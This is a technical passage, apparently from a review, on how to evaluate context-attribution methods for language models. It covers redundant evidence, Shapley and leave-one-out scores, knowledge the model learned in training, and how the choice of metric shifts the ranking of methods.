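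Exact Shapley values don't shrink as fast, but identical copies can get very different scores when the values are estimated from a few random orders. In each order, the copy added first gets the whole effect. With five copies and five orders, any given copy has a 33% chance of never coming first and so scoring zero. This probably explains much of the Shapley value's weak result when Wang and colleagues planted five copies of an instruction. That chance implies a precision of about 0.67 with five orders, and they measured 0.68 on MuSiQue. With the 20 orders they also tried, a copy would almost always come first at least once, which fits the much higher precision they found.

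Retrieved documents often share content, which also conflicts with a step in Kernel SHAP that treats documents as independent. Randl, Rocchietti and colleagues (2026) leave out that step in *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations*. To make the estimates more stable, they apply the method to many samples of the same model runs and average the scores. They limit the runs to ten per document, so ten documents need 100 runs instead of the 1,024 it would take to cover every subset.

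When an evaluator plants several copies of a source, removing one copy at a time won't show that each matters, because the remaining copies still support the answer. A better check is to remove all the copies, confirm that the answer changes, and then restore each one alone to confirm that it is enough to bring back the original answer.

Human labels are unreliable when annotators mark only one copy of a repeated fact. If they mark s1 and s3 in the bridge context but overlook s2, the Shapley value's average precision is 0.71, below leave-one-out's 0.86. Marking s2 as well reverses the order, with 1.00 for the Shapley value and 0.91 for leave-one-out.

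### Copies and partners

Sources can also depend on each other in the opposite way, when each helps little without the other. The heron question was close to this, because the sentence naming the keeper helped only alongside the one about the heron. In the next table, two sources A and B raise the log-probability of an answer by 3 only when both are present, and nothing else affects it.

| How A and B work | Leave-one-out, each | Shapley value, each | Interaction |
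|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 0 | 1.5 | −3 |
| Their effects add up | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Both are needed | 3 | 1.5 | 3 |

If $v$ is the log-probability, the interaction in the last column is

$$I = v(A,B) - v(A) - v(B) + v(\emptyset)$$

It is negative when the sources duplicate each other and positive when they need each other.

The Shapley value is the same in all three rows, so a reader who sees two scores of 1.5 can't tell whether the sources are interchangeable. Leave-one-out distinguishes these cases, but it gives a copy a score of zero, the same as an irrelevant source such as the sentence about floods.

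Ye and Yoganarasimhan (2026) point out in *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* that dropping two identical documents because each scores zero can lose all the value they had together. If someone removed every zero-scored source from the bridge context, only the designer sentence would remain, and the probability of "1931" would fall from 0.80 to 0.05.

Comparing the two scores is more informative than using either alone. The date sentences each have a leave-one-out score of 0 and a Shapley value of 1.23, which suggests that something else in the context can replace each one. The designer sentence has scores of 0.69 and 0.54, which suggests that its effect depends on another part of the context. But the comparison doesn't identify the other part in either case, and a long context may contain many candidates.

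Both relations can occur in the same answer. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Jiang, Zhu and Zhu, 2026) studies language models working together rather than sources in a prompt, but the arithmetic is the same. In one example, a diagnosis is worth 10 points, and either agents A and B together or agent C alone can produce it. The Shapley value gives A and B 1.67 points each and C 6.67. Leave-one-out would give all three zero, because removing any one agent still leaves others who can produce the diagnosis.

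### Repeated facts in long documents

*One Fact, Many Places* (Yuan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) measures how often real documents repeat a fact and how this repetition affects evaluation. It covers long visual documents, such as company reports, academic papers and slide decks, where a chart and a sentence may state the same fact, so the results may differ for plain text. One question in its dataset asks for the highest share of voters who saw "more mudslinging than in past elections". The answer, 92%, appears in a chart and in the text on page 7, and again in a chart and a sentence on page 34, but the dataset marks only the first chart as correct.

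They counted a location as a strict copy if it stated the same value for the same thing and was enough to establish the fact. In their main sample from MMLongBench-Doc, a set of questions about long PDFs, 19.5% of questions had a strict copy outside the marked locations. This figure is probably too low, because a language model annotated the questions and missed some copies. When two people checked 15 questions that it had labelled as having no copies, both found copies in two of them. Correcting for such misses raises the estimate to 30–33%, though a correction based on 15 questions is imprecise. Copies were most common in financial reports.

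For the removal experiment, Yuan and colleagues selected 157 facts, 59 with copies and 98 controls whose key wording or number appeared only in the marked location. For the main comparison, they gave each model six pages, covered parts of them with grey boxes, and asked the question again. If a model read text instead of page images, they replaced the covered parts with a placeholder. They left the three facts whose copies were all on the same page out of this comparison.

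The percentages below cover only questions the model answered correctly with nothing hidden. The main measure is the *redundancy effect*, the share of these questions that the model still answers correctly when only the marked location is hidden but gets wrong when every known copy is hidden.

| Model | Redundancy effect | Correct with marked location hidden | Correct with all copies hidden | Controls correct with marked location hidden | Questions with copies |
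|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (text only) | 56% | 76% | 20% | 11% | 25 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 55% | 86% | 31% | 16% | 29 |
| InternVL3-8B | 46% | 77% | 31% | 20% | 26 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 41% | 94% | 53% | 33% | 32 |

For 41% to 56% of these answers, hiding one location would wrongly suggest that the answer didn't depend on the fact. Hiding random text of the same total area changed only 4% to 10% of answers, so the loss of text alone doesn't explain the effect. But the samples are small, and the 95% interval for Qwen2.5-VL-7B runs from 37% to 75%. Yuan and colleagues also chose the facts and made sure the six pages contained a copy, so these figures don't estimate how often the problem occurs in ordinary use.

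Two models failed a check that the researchers had set in advance. Excluding controls that a model could answer without the document, at most 20% were supposed to stay correct with the marked location hidden, but 20.4% did for InternVL3-8B and 28.4% for GPT-6.1 Sol. Often the fact was still visible, for instance in a picture that the text search had missed. This weakens the experiment as a measure of what hiding a fact does, but it can't account for the redundancy effect, because an overlooked copy keeps the answer correct under both kinds of masking and so makes the effect look smaller.

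Yuan and colleagues then ran ContextCite on the text-only model, using 128 ablations and blocks of text as sources. The best-ranked marked block had an average rank of 13.0 when the fact had copies and 2.7 in the controls. The 13.0 average is very uncertain (95% interval 3.0 to 29.4) because it comes from only 24 questions. The scores differ more clearly. With copies present, the marked block received about a third of the score it had in the controls, and all the copies together received about as much as a control's marked block. This roughly matches the predictions for two or three copies in the linear-fit column above. However, individual scores were unstable, with a rank correlation of only 0.46 between the results from 64 and 128 ablations.

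Redundancy can also affect which questions enter a benchmark. DocAttriBench was built by hiding each element of a page in turn, marking the one whose removal made the answer least probable, and filtering out ambiguous cases. Yuan and colleagues compared the benchmark with the original set of questions. It had kept 68% of the questions whose evidence had no copy (78 of 115), but only 37% of those whose evidence did (11 of 30). The gap appeared for charts, tables, figures and text. They didn't have the filtering records, so they can't prove that the filter caused it. If it did, a method could do well on the benchmark partly because the filter had removed many of the questions where hiding one element at a time fails.

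### Marking every copy as correct

The most direct remedy for human-labelled tests is to mark every copy of the evidence as gold, which can change results considerably. Yuan and colleagues examined 46 questions whose evidence had a copy on another page. The search method BM25 ranked a marked page first for 19.6% of these questions, and this rose to 43.5% when pages with copies were also accepted. For ColQwen2, which searches page images, the figure rose from 43.5% to 56.5%.

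The evaluator also has to decide how many copies a method must find. If s1, s2 and s3 are all gold, a method that selects s1 and s3 has a recall of only two thirds, although a reader needs no other source. Yuan and colleagues therefore count a marked source as found if the selected sources cover its facts. When they applied this rule to the citations of 65 systems, 11.4% of pairwise comparisons reversed. The old rule had favoured systems that cited many sources. One system that cited fewer than two sources on average rose from 20th place to 4th among all 91 systems tested.

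This remedy takes a lot of work because someone has to search the whole context for each fact. Simple automation didn't replace the search. Matching numbers and quoted phrases had a precision of 0.21, because a figure like "41%" can refer to unrelated things. Two small open models did better as judges, but one missed many copies and the other accepted too many false ones.

Complete labels also don't show which copy the model used. They mark s1 and s2 as equally good evidence for a reader, but the model may have taken the year entirely from s1. For a contributive method, accepting either source avoids penalising a reasonable answer when the true one is unknown.

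### Removing copies as a group

An evaluator can remove copies together instead of accepting them in the labels. The year then ranks above the designer, as it did when both date sentences came from one web page. Once the groups of copies are known, this takes no more runs than ordinary leave-one-out, but finding the groups by trial would take far more.

Yuan and colleagues automated the search for groups. A model extracts the fact and its key wording from the marked location. A search program then collects passages that contain the wording or resemble the fact, the model checks whether each passage establishes the fact by itself, and the program hides those that do. When only the marked location was hidden, 76–86% of answers survived in the three models they compared. Hiding the detected groups reduced this to 32–38%, and hiding the annotated copies reduced it to 20–24%.

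The detector still missed many copies. After a reviewer corrected the labels, its precision was 0.68 and its recall was 0.55, below the 0.70 recall the researchers had required. Hiding every passage that contained the key wording, without checking it, left even fewer correct answers (8% to 21%). But this hid three times as much area, and only 27% of the extra passages were real copies, compared with 61% for the checked groups. It also changed the outcome for 9.5% of the correctly answered controls, compared with 3.3%. A larger drop in correct answers is therefore not always evidence of a better group, because the evaluator may also have hidden other useful text.

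Grouping sources by similarity alone can also put sources that support different answers in the same group. "The Eastgate bridge opened in 1931" and "The Eastgate bridge opened in 1928" are almost identical as text, but removing them together could hide that the first raises the probability of "1931" and the second lowers it.

Even perfectly removing every source that states a fact shows only that the answer depends on that fact. Yuan and colleagues stress that when sources A and B both state the fact, hiding either or both can't show which one the model read. Reusing the attention weights from the original run might help, but it changes the model's computation in a way that deleting text does not.

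### Testing whether a source is enough

A source that scores zero under removal may still be sufficient on its own. In the bridge example, a date sentence alone gives "1931" a probability of 0.40, while the flood sentence alone leaves it at 0.04, the same as an empty context. Running the model once with each source alone therefore separates useful copies from irrelevant text, and each run is short because it contains only one source.

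This test undervalues sources that support the answer only in combination with another source, such as the designer sentence. Combining it with removal solves part of the problem, because copies score high when kept alone and sources that depend on each other score high when removed.

Both tests can still miss a source that has a copy and affects the answer only in combination with another source. Suppose the context for the heron question contains two copies of p1, the sentence naming the keeper. Removing one copy leaves the probability of "heron" at 0.90, and keeping only one copy gives 0.01, the same as an empty context. The sentence looks irrelevant in both tests, but removing both copies lowers the probability to 0.30. The Shapley value gives each copy a small positive score of 0.18, compared with 4.13 for the sentence about the heron, so it detects the copies but does not show how they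 are related.

### Measuring interactions

Interactions describe these relations directly. With the designer sentence present, the interaction between s1 and s2 is −2.77, which correctly indicates that they are substitutes. The interaction between s1 and the designer sentence depends on the rest of the context. It is 0.47 without s2 and zero with s2, which already supplies the year.

Measuring every pair in a context of 42 sentences takes 904 runs, including the full context and the single removals. Pairs aren't enough when a fact has three or more copies. If the evaluator starts from the full context and removes any two of three copies, the third still supplies the answer, so every pairwise interaction is zero. Detecting the group requires removing all three sources at once, and the number of possible interactions doubles with every additional source.

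Jiang and colleagues avoid these reruns by having a language model read the record of a single run and infer which contributions could have supported each part of the result. They use these inferences to write the result as a sum of interaction terms. In the diagnosis example, the terms are +1 for A and B together, +1 for C, and −1 for all three. The negative term corrects for counting the same diagnosis twice. Dividing each term equally among its members and multiplying by 10 gives the Shapley values of 1.67 each for A and B and 6.67 for C.

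The result depends on which model reads the record. When Jiang and colleagues replaced the model with four others, the rankings of the agents stayed similar, with correlations of at least 0.81. But the links the models found sometimes barely overlapped, with a Jaccard index (the shared fraction of all links found) as low as 0.056. Overlap rose to at least 0.61 when they compared only which agents the links involved. The rankings therefore depended less on the choice of model than the findings about exactly which contributions were interchangeable.

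### Dividing the credit

Shapley-based methods give equal credit to sources that play the same role, but exact values require testing every subset. Patel, Zhou and Fanti (2025), in *MaxShapley*, make the calculation cheap by changing what the sources divide. A language model splits the answer into key points and scores how well each source supports each point. The value of a set of sources $A$ is then

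$$U(A) = \sum_j w_j \max_{i \in A} v_{ij}$$

where $v_{ij}$ is the support that source $i$ gives to point $j$, and $w_j$ is the weight of that point. Only the best available support counts, so adding an equally good copy doesn't increase the total.

The Shapley value of such a maximum has a simple form. If two sources support a point with scores of 1 and 0.8, they share the first 0.8 equally and the stronger source keeps the remaining 0.2. They receive 0.6 and 0.4. With equal scores, they would receive 0.5 each. For $m$ sources in increasing order of support, with $v_0 = 0$, the source in position $r$ receives

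$$\phi_r = \sum_{\ell=1}^{r} \frac{v_\ell - v_{\ell-1}}{m-\ell+1}$$

Suppose the bridge answer has two equally weighted key points, the designer and the year, and the relevant sentences fully support them. MaxShapley gives 0.5 to the designer sentence and 0.25 to each date sentence. Shapley values computed from the model's log-probabilities also split the credit for the year equally, but they rank the date sentences above the designer sentence because they give the year a larger share of the total credit.

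Patel and colleagues tested MaxShapley on about 100 questions from each of three datasets, with six sources per question. On MuSiQue, it used 5.4% of the tokens that the full Shapley calculation needed, and the sources it chose had a Jaccard index of 0.88 with human labels. Kernel SHAP needed about 15 times as many tokens as MaxShapley for similar agreement.

MaxShapley takes less compute because it never removes sources and then reruns the model that wrote the answer. It measures how well each document supports the answer, so it will credit a document that states the answer even if the model ignored it. It suits a search company that wants to pay the publishers whose pages support its answers, but it can't establish which pages caused those answers.

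Ye and Yoganarasimhan's method, Cluster Shapley, reduces the number of reruns by grouping similar documents. It calculates a Shapley value for each group and divides that value equally among the group's members. Eight documents have 255 non-empty subsets, whereas four groups have only 15. On summaries of Amazon reviews, the method needed fewer evaluations than general-purpose approximations to reach the same accuracy. Broader groups require fewer runs, but documents that may differ in quality then receive equal credit.

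Splitting credit equally among copies may be unfair when the copies have different owners. Suppose two publishers each state the year once and split the credit equally. If one of them then posts the statement on four pages and the search returns all five pages, that publisher gets four fifths of the credit without adding any information. Cluster Shapley has the same weakness if all five pages fall into one group. Counting each publisher once within a group would prevent this, but it requires knowing who owns each page and whether one publisher copied another.

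Dividing credit can also hide the source of an error. If five pages repeat the same false claim, each may score lower than another page that had much less influence than the five combined, and someone who reads only the top results may miss the claim. For debugging, reporting the group's total score and listing its members is more useful.

Some sources that repeat a claim may deserve extra credit because independent confirmation makes the claim more reliable. Patel and colleagues describe an extension in which $t$ equally good sources share a total credit of $1 + \lambda(t-1)$ instead of 1. With $\lambda = 0$, two sources get 0.5 each, as before, and with $\lambda = 0.5$ they get 0.75 each. Patel and colleagues warn that this can mislead when the sources are syndicated articles or minor rewrites of the same evidence, and suggest removing duplicates or capping the total first.

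## When the model already knows the answer

A model may have already learned a fact in the context during training. Suppose s1 is the only sentence in the bridge context that gives the opening date. For the model we have used so far, removing s1 lowers the probability of "1931" from 0.80 to 0.05, so the leave-one-out score of s1 is $\ln(0.80/0.05) = 2.77$. Now consider an informed model, which learned in training when Ada Holt's bridge opened. Suppose it gives "1931" a probability of 0.95 with the full context, and 0.90 either without s1 or with no context. The leave-one-out score of s1 is then only $\ln(0.95/0.90) = 0.05$, although the sentence, question and answer are the same.

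Knowledge stored in the model's weights is harder to deal with than copies within the context. An evaluator can remove s1 and s2 together, but no edit to the prompt removes a fact from the weights. The Shapley value doesn't help either. It shares credit among copies in the context, but the model's memory isn't one of the sources and is available in every run, even with an empty context. The Shapley values of all the sources therefore add up to 0.05 for the informed model, compared with 3.00 for the original model.

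### Is the low score an error?

On the contributive reading, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues adopt, 0.05 is correct, because the informed model would almost certainly have written "1931" without s1.

In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller argue that a method should score a passage highly if it supports the answer, whether or not the model has learned the same thing elsewhere. They distinguish between whether a passage's text contributes to an answer and whether the knowledge it carries does. In their example, a model correctly states that the function df.append() works in version 1.x of pandas, a Python library. A passage in the documentation supports this, but it may get a low score because the model already knew it. A system that discards low-scoring passages would then lose the evidence a user needs to check the answer.

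The practical worry is justified, because a score near zero can mean either that a passage is irrelevant or that the model already knew what it contains. But a score that doesn't account for what the model knew is close to corroborative attribution. Someone who wants to keep supporting evidence can use a corroborative method and leave the meaning of contributive scores unchanged.

Neither position settles whether the informed model used s1. The model may have taken the year from s1 even though it would have produced the year from memory without it. Removing s1 shows that the sentence was unnecessary, but not that the model ignored it. The score of 0.05 therefore accurately measures the difference s1 made, but may understate how much the model used it.

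### A model before and after it learns the material

Trinh and colleagues controlled what the models knew by fine-tuning copies of Llama-3-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B on a collection of cybersecurity documents. Their dataset, WMDP-Cyber++, has 1,987 multiple-choice questions with six passages each, three from the training collection and three from a collection withheld from fine-tuning. GPT-4o chose the most relevant passages and joined them into one document, keeping a marker for each. Without context, fine-tuning raised accuracy from 42.2% to 76.6% for Llama-3-8B and from 53.8% to 96.8% for Qwen3-8B.

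They propose four measures. The *base-model context attribution score* (BCS) is the geometric mean of utility (how much of the context's accuracy gain the top $k$ passages recover alone) and removal impact (how much of that gain is lost without them), which we introduced with the top-k tests. They compute it on the model before fine-tuning.

*Cross-model context attribution consistency* (CAC) compares a method's ranking of the passages on the base model with its ranking on the fine-tuned copy. It uses rank-biased overlap, which gives more weight to the top places. If $A_d$ is the share of passages that the top $d$ places of the two rankings have in common, then

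$$\text{CAC} = (1-\rho)\sum_{d \ge 1} \rho^{\,d-1} A_d$$

With $\rho = 0.5$, the value used in the main results, agreement on first place alone accounts for half the total weight. Identical rankings score 1.

A method could be consistent by being wrong in the same way on both models, so the *attribution preservation score* (APS) takes the harmonic mean of the two:

$$\text{APS} = \frac{2 \cdot \text{BCS} \cdot \text{CAC}}{\text{BCS} + \text{CAC}}$$

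*Source separation precision* (SSP) tests whether attribution scores can be used to tell where a passage came from. It covers only questions that, without context, the fine-tuned copy answers correctly and the base model doesn't. A rule converts each passage's attribution score into a label, either "in the weights" or "in the context only". SSP is the share of correct labels. Half the passages come from each source, so random guessing gives an SSP of about 0.5.

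| Method | CAC, Llama-3-8B | CAC, Qwen3-8B | CAC, Qwen3-32B | BCS at k = 1, Llama-3-8B | BCS at k = 1, Qwen3-8B | BCS at k = 1, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| TokenShapley | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.17 |
| AttriBoT | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| TracLLM | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.46 |

TracLLM had the highest BCS in seven of the nine combinations of model and $k$ (1, 2 or 3), but its CAC was the lowest or joint lowest on every model. On Qwen3-8B at $k=3$, its low CAC put it behind TokenShapley on APS (0.45 against 0.47), despite a higher BCS (0.65 against 0.53). SSP was close to 0.5 everywhere, and the best result was 0.52.

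Fine-tuning also lowered the scores from ContextCite, AttriBoT and TracLLM, which all depend on the probability of the answer. TokenShapley's scores, which come from the model's internal representations, hardly changed. These results fit the bridge example and are good evidence that learned knowledge lowers removal-based scores.

### Testing the design

The CAC values need a chance level for comparison. Two random rankings of six passages would have a CAC of 0.31 to 0.33, depending on how the formula treats places beyond the sixth. AttriBoT and TracLLM scored 0.34 to 0.36 on the two smaller models, so their rankings before and after fine-tuning agreed only slightly more than random rankings would. New knowledge may not be the only cause of the low agreement. ContextCite, for instance, uses random ablations, so its ranking can change between two runs on the same model. Measuring CAC for repeated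 runs, and for a copy fine-tuned on unrelated documents, would show how much of the change comes from the knowledge. The definition also allows the base model and its copy to give different answers, in which case faithful rankings should differ too.

A high CAC also may not be desirable. Text similarity doesn't use the model, so it would give the same ranking both times and get a perfect CAC of 1. On the contributive reading, scores should change when the model learns what a passage contains.

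Fine-tuning is an imperfect substitute for pretraining. The base models correctly answered far more than the 25% of questions expected from guessing among four options, so they had probably learned some of the material already, and they may have seen the "withheld" documents in pretraining. Three rounds of training on one narrow collection may also change how a model uses context in general. Trinh and colleagues explain that they cannot inspect or control the pretraining data of public models, and they recommend trying other fine-tuning methods. They also define SSP using questions and answers drawn from the training data. If the copies trained on the questions, they may have memorised answers without learning the facts in the passages.

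A more basic problem with the separation test is that it labels low-scoring passages "in the weights" even if they are irrelevant. For AttriBoT and TokenShapley, it labels a passage "in the context only" if the passage has at least one sixth of the total positive score. For ContextCite and TracLLM, it divides each positive score by the highest one and applies the same label if the result is at least $p/(1+p)$, where $p$ measures how well the model can produce the answer without context.

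SSP also uses only questions that the fine-tuned copy can answer without context, so the copy needs none of the six passages, whichever collection they came from. A perfect contributive method could score all six at about zero, and labelling them all "in the weights" would give an SSP of exactly 0.5. The near-chance results therefore show that the scores can't be used to identify a passage's origin, but the scores could still measure its effect correctly. The cut-offs probably don't explain the results, because the AUROC, which covers every possible threshold, was also about 0.5.

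### How many questions lie behind BCS?

Utility and removal impact divide one difference in accuracy by another, so the total number of questions cancels out. If the context lets a model answer a net 16 more questions correctly, both measures must be multiples of 1/16. For Llama-3-8B, 21 of the 24 published values, including 0.06, 0.19, 0.38 and 0.63, match multiples of 1/16 after rounding. The other three are utilities for TokenShapley. For Qwen3-8B, all 24 values match multiples of 1/43 after rounding.

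Trinh and colleagues don't state how many questions they used for BCS. The pattern in their rounded figures suggests net gains of about 16 and 43 questions, but doesn't prove it. If they used all 1,987 questions, the context raised Llama's accuracy by less than one percentage point. If they used far fewer, the gain was larger. Either way, one question more or less would change a Llama value by 0.06.

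The results for Llama also vary in ways that suggest noise. TracLLM's removal impact is 0.75 when its top passage is removed but only 0.38 when its top two are removed. If the net gain was 16 questions, the model lost 12 correct answers without the top passage and 6 without the top two. TokenShapley's utility falls from 0.59 to 0.30 when the model receives a third passage. TracLLM leads more consistently on the two Qwen models, but the ranking of methods on Llama is weak evidence for choosing among them.

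### Changing a fact in the passages

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, test where an answer came from by changing the passages instead of removing them. They find a number, usually a year, that appears in both the answer and the retrieved passages. They replace it everywhere in the passages with a false one and ask the question again. The model followed the context if it gives the false value, and used its memory if it repeats the original. They discard answers with neither value, and most answers with both. In the bridge context, they would change 1931 to, say, 1928 in both date sentences and see which year the model wrote.

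They used 800 questions from ASQA, a set of factual questions with long answers, and retrieved five passages for each.

| Model | Answers from memory | Answers decided | Share from memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 6 | 498 | 1.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 27 | 417 | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 38 | 456 | 8.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35 | 426 | 8.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 56 | 420 | 13.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70 | 446 | 15.7% |

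In the four largest models, 89% to 100% of the answers from memory still cited a passage, even though every passage that had contained the original value now gave a different one.

These rates depend on how far the new value is from the true one. For Qwen2.5-7B, the rate was 4.6% when a year was changed by 2 to 5 years, 8.2% for 18 to 40 years, and 16.3% for 120 to 200 years. Rejecting an absurd date may be reasonable, so Abbas and colleagues describe the measure as resistance to contradicting evidence. The smallest change best approximates ordinary use.

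An early version of the test also left the true value in passage titles. A passage headed "2016 Summer Olympics" might have 2029 in its text, and a model that took 2016 from the heading was counted as using its memory. Changing the titles too, and excluding questions that contained the value, cut the rate for Qwen2.5-7B from 18.7% to 8.2%. The same mistake could affect any planted-source test that alters facts.

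Another difficulty is that Qwen2.5-14B often gave the false value but added that the source looked wrong. It did this in 140 cases, a quarter of its records. The published rate counts these answers as following the context, and leaving them out would raise it from 13.3% to 20.0%. Three annotators who judged a sample of this model's answers tended to classify such answers as coming from memory. Their majority verdict agreed with the automatic labels 82.8% of the time.

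Abbas and colleagues then checked whether attribution scores could identify which answers came from memory. Leave-one-out had an AUROC of 0.541 to 0.667, depending on the model. ContextCite, which they ran only on Qwen2.5-7B, had an AUROC of 0.507, with a 95% interval from 0.413 to 0.605. They note that none of the methods they compared was designed for this task. A removal score measures how much a passage affects an answer's probability, and that effect can be small either because the model used another passage or because it answered from memory.

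Entailment models were also close to chance. The paper's explanation is that a model answering from memory picks a citation that agrees with its answer. But in this experiment no passage contained the remembered value, so a good entailment model should have detected the conflict between the answer and the cited passage. The result may be due as much to weak entailment models as to the nature of the task.

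The best signal compared the model's uncertainty with and without the context at the exact position of the value. Its AUROC was 0.697 to 0.877, but it mostly detects which values the model has memorized. Qwen2.5-7B could produce the value without context for 220 answers, yet it took only 29 of these from memory and followed the edited passages in the other 191. This supports the view that a near-zero removal score is poor evidence that the model didn't use a source. The result isn't conclusive, because the passages contradicted the model's memory, and a model may behave differently when the two agree.

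### Looking for memory inside the model

When the context and the model's memory agree, the answer is the same whichever one the model uses, so some researchers look for a difference in the model's internal activity. In *The Attribution Blind Spot*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) run a model with and without a passage and compare its internal state at the last token. They reduce the difference to one number for each selected layer and train a classifier on these numbers to predict whether the passage was in the training data.

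The evaluation used 250 short Wikipedia passages for each of nine models. Passages from before March 2017 counted as training data and those from after February 2018 as unseen. The classifier had an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.95, compared with 0.55 to 0.60 for the best methods that use only the passage's likelihood. On BookMIA, a set of book excerpts, a version of the method scored 0.84 to 0.97 on three models. On another benchmark, MIMIR, it performed at chance (0.49 to 0.55).

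Yu and colleagues stress that seeing a passage in training only makes it possible for a model to answer from memory, and that their method can't show which source a particular answer used. The labels may also be wrong, because the models they tested date from 2024 and their training data probably included many Wikipedia articles from after February 2018. If so, the classifier may partly have detected the age of the articles. Choosing unseen passages on similar topics changed the results little, but it doesn't remove differences in age. Yu and colleagues attribute the failure on MIMIR to its two groups coming from different collections, which is puzzling because such a difference would normally make the groups easier to tell apart.

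Another approach is to ask the model for its source. In *Context or Knowledge*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) gave four models a one-sentence document and a simple question, such as the capital of France, then asked whether the answer came from the document or the model's own knowledge. The models answered "Paris" whether the document supported that answer or was unrelated, but they credited the document only when it supported the answer. Removing the supporting document would not have changed the answer, so leave-one-out could give it a low score even though the model named it as the source.

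To find out what these reports depend on, Afendulev and colleagues edited the stored results of the model's computation after it had answered. Removing or replacing the stored results for the document never changed the report, but replacing those for the question and answer with results from a run with a different document always changed it, even though the words of the question and answer were identical. The reports therefore depend on a trace left while the model was answering. The researchers caution that this trace may record that the document contained the answer, that the model used it, or both, and they don't claim that such reports are generally accurate.

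A cleaner test uses examples in which only one of the two sources, the context or the model's own knowledge, contains the answer. Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, build paired examples this way after extensively testing what the model knows. The design determines which source each example is labelled with, but it leaves out the difficult case in which both sources contain the answer.

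### Asking without the context first

Before evaluating an attribution method, it makes sense to ask the model each question without the context. Models can score well above zero this way on common datasets. *LastingBench* (2025) reports exact-match scores without context of up to 0.41 on Hotpot QA. Qwen3-8B scored 0.28 on Hotpot QA but 0.07 on MuSiQue, so the choice of dataset matters. On *MGAL* (2026), a benchmark of long documents, average accuracy was 0.73 with the context and 0.31 without it.

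*RECON* (2026) uses the check to filter its questions. Three models tried all 1,604 questions without context and were allowed to abstain, and the 190 questions (11.8%) that at least two of them answered correctly were removed. For context attribution, the evaluator should run the check on the model under test, because another model may know different facts. Some correct answers to multiple-choice questions will be lucky guesses, so it helps to repeat each question with the options in a different order.

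The probability of the original answer is more informative than whether the new answer is correct. When removing the whole context hardly lowers that probability, as with the informed bridge model, a low score for a supporting source isn't evidence against a contributive method. It seems better to report questions where this happens separately than to delete them, since they show whether a method gives low scores when the context makes little difference.

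The check shows whether a model can answer without the context, but not whether it used the context when it had it, as the 191 answers that followed the edited passages demonstrate. It can also miss partial knowledge. Suppose a model has learned that Ada Holt designed the Eastgate bridge but not when the bridge opened. It will fail the question without the context, so the question passes the filter, but removing the sentence about the designer may have no effect because the model already knows that fact. For questions that combine several facts, the evaluator should therefore ask about each fact separately without the context, for example "Who designed the Eastgate bridge?"

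## How the choice of metric changes the ranking of methods

An evaluator choosing an attribution method needs to know whether the tests agree on which is best. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, published in July 2026, has the data to check this for two tests, the top-k drop and the LDS. Besides its tests with fine-tuned models, it reports both metrics for ContextCite, AttriBoT, TracLLM and TokenShapley on three models and five datasets. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B on TyDi QA, with each method's rank in brackets.

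| Method | Top-1 drop | Top-5 drop | LDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 61.66 (2) | 120.02 (4) | 0.96 (1) |
| AttriBoT | 99.75 (1) | 146.37 (2) | 0.94 (2) |
| TracLLM | 50.23 (3) | 147.34 (1) | 0.76 (3) |
| TokenShapley | 49.81 (4) | 140.27 (3) | 0.56 (4) |

ContextCite ranks first by LDS but last by top-5 drop, where its drop is the smallest. Trinh and colleagues nevertheless find that the two metrics "produce similar rankings across datasets". They take this as a sign that both measure how sensitive the answer's likelihood is to changes in the context.

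### Counting the reversals

Three models and five datasets make 15 settings. LDS ranks the methods in the same order in all 15: ContextCite, AttriBoT, TracLLM, TokenShapley. The four methods form six pairs per setting, so for each value of $k$ we can compare the order of 90 pairs under the top-k drop with their order under LDS.

| Drop compared with LDS | Reversed pairs, of 90 | Reversed pairs without TokenShapley, of 45 | Average rank correlation | Settings with the same winner, of 15 |
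|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-1 | 16 | 14 | 0.76 | 3 |
| Top-3 | 9 | 8 | 0.81 | 11 |
| Top-5 | 19 | 18 | 0.67 | 11 (one tied) |

Two unrelated metrics would order about 45 of the 90 pairs differently, so Trinh and colleagues are right that these two mostly agree. But much of the agreement is that TokenShapley is the weakest method, with the lowest LDS in every setting and nearly always the smallest drop. Over the three values of $k$, only 4 of the 135 comparisons involving TokenShapley change direction between the metrics, compared with 40 of the 135 among the other three methods. In 12 of the 15 settings, the method with the highest LDS differs from the one with the largest top-1 drop.

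Many of these reversals involve tiny differences. With Llama-3-8B on Natural Questions, for example, AttriBoT leads ContextCite on the top-1 drop by 34.21 to 34.07. At $k=5$, AttriBoT and TracLLM swap places in 11 settings, and their drops differ by less than 3% in ten of them. Trinh and colleagues give no confidence intervals, so we can't tell which small reversals would recur with a second sample of questions.

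### Metrics that favour their own kind of method

Trinh and colleagues explain the pattern by arguing that each metric favours the method that uses the same operation. The top-1 drop removes one source from the full context, as leave-one-out does to compute its scores. LDS tests predictions on random ablations, and ContextCite fits its weights to random ablations. The results are consistent with this explanation. AttriBoT, which approximates leave-one-out, has the largest top-1 drop in 12 of the 15 settings, and ContextCite has the highest LDS in all 15.

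The LDS results are still informative despite the match. A linear formula can fit one set of ablations and fail on the next, so ContextCite's values of 0.77 to 0.97 are evidence that a sum of separate effects describes these answers fairly well. They can't establish that predicting random ablations is a better goal than finding the single most important source. As the bridge example showed, leave-one-out would get a perfect LDS if the evaluator removed one source at a time instead of about half of them.

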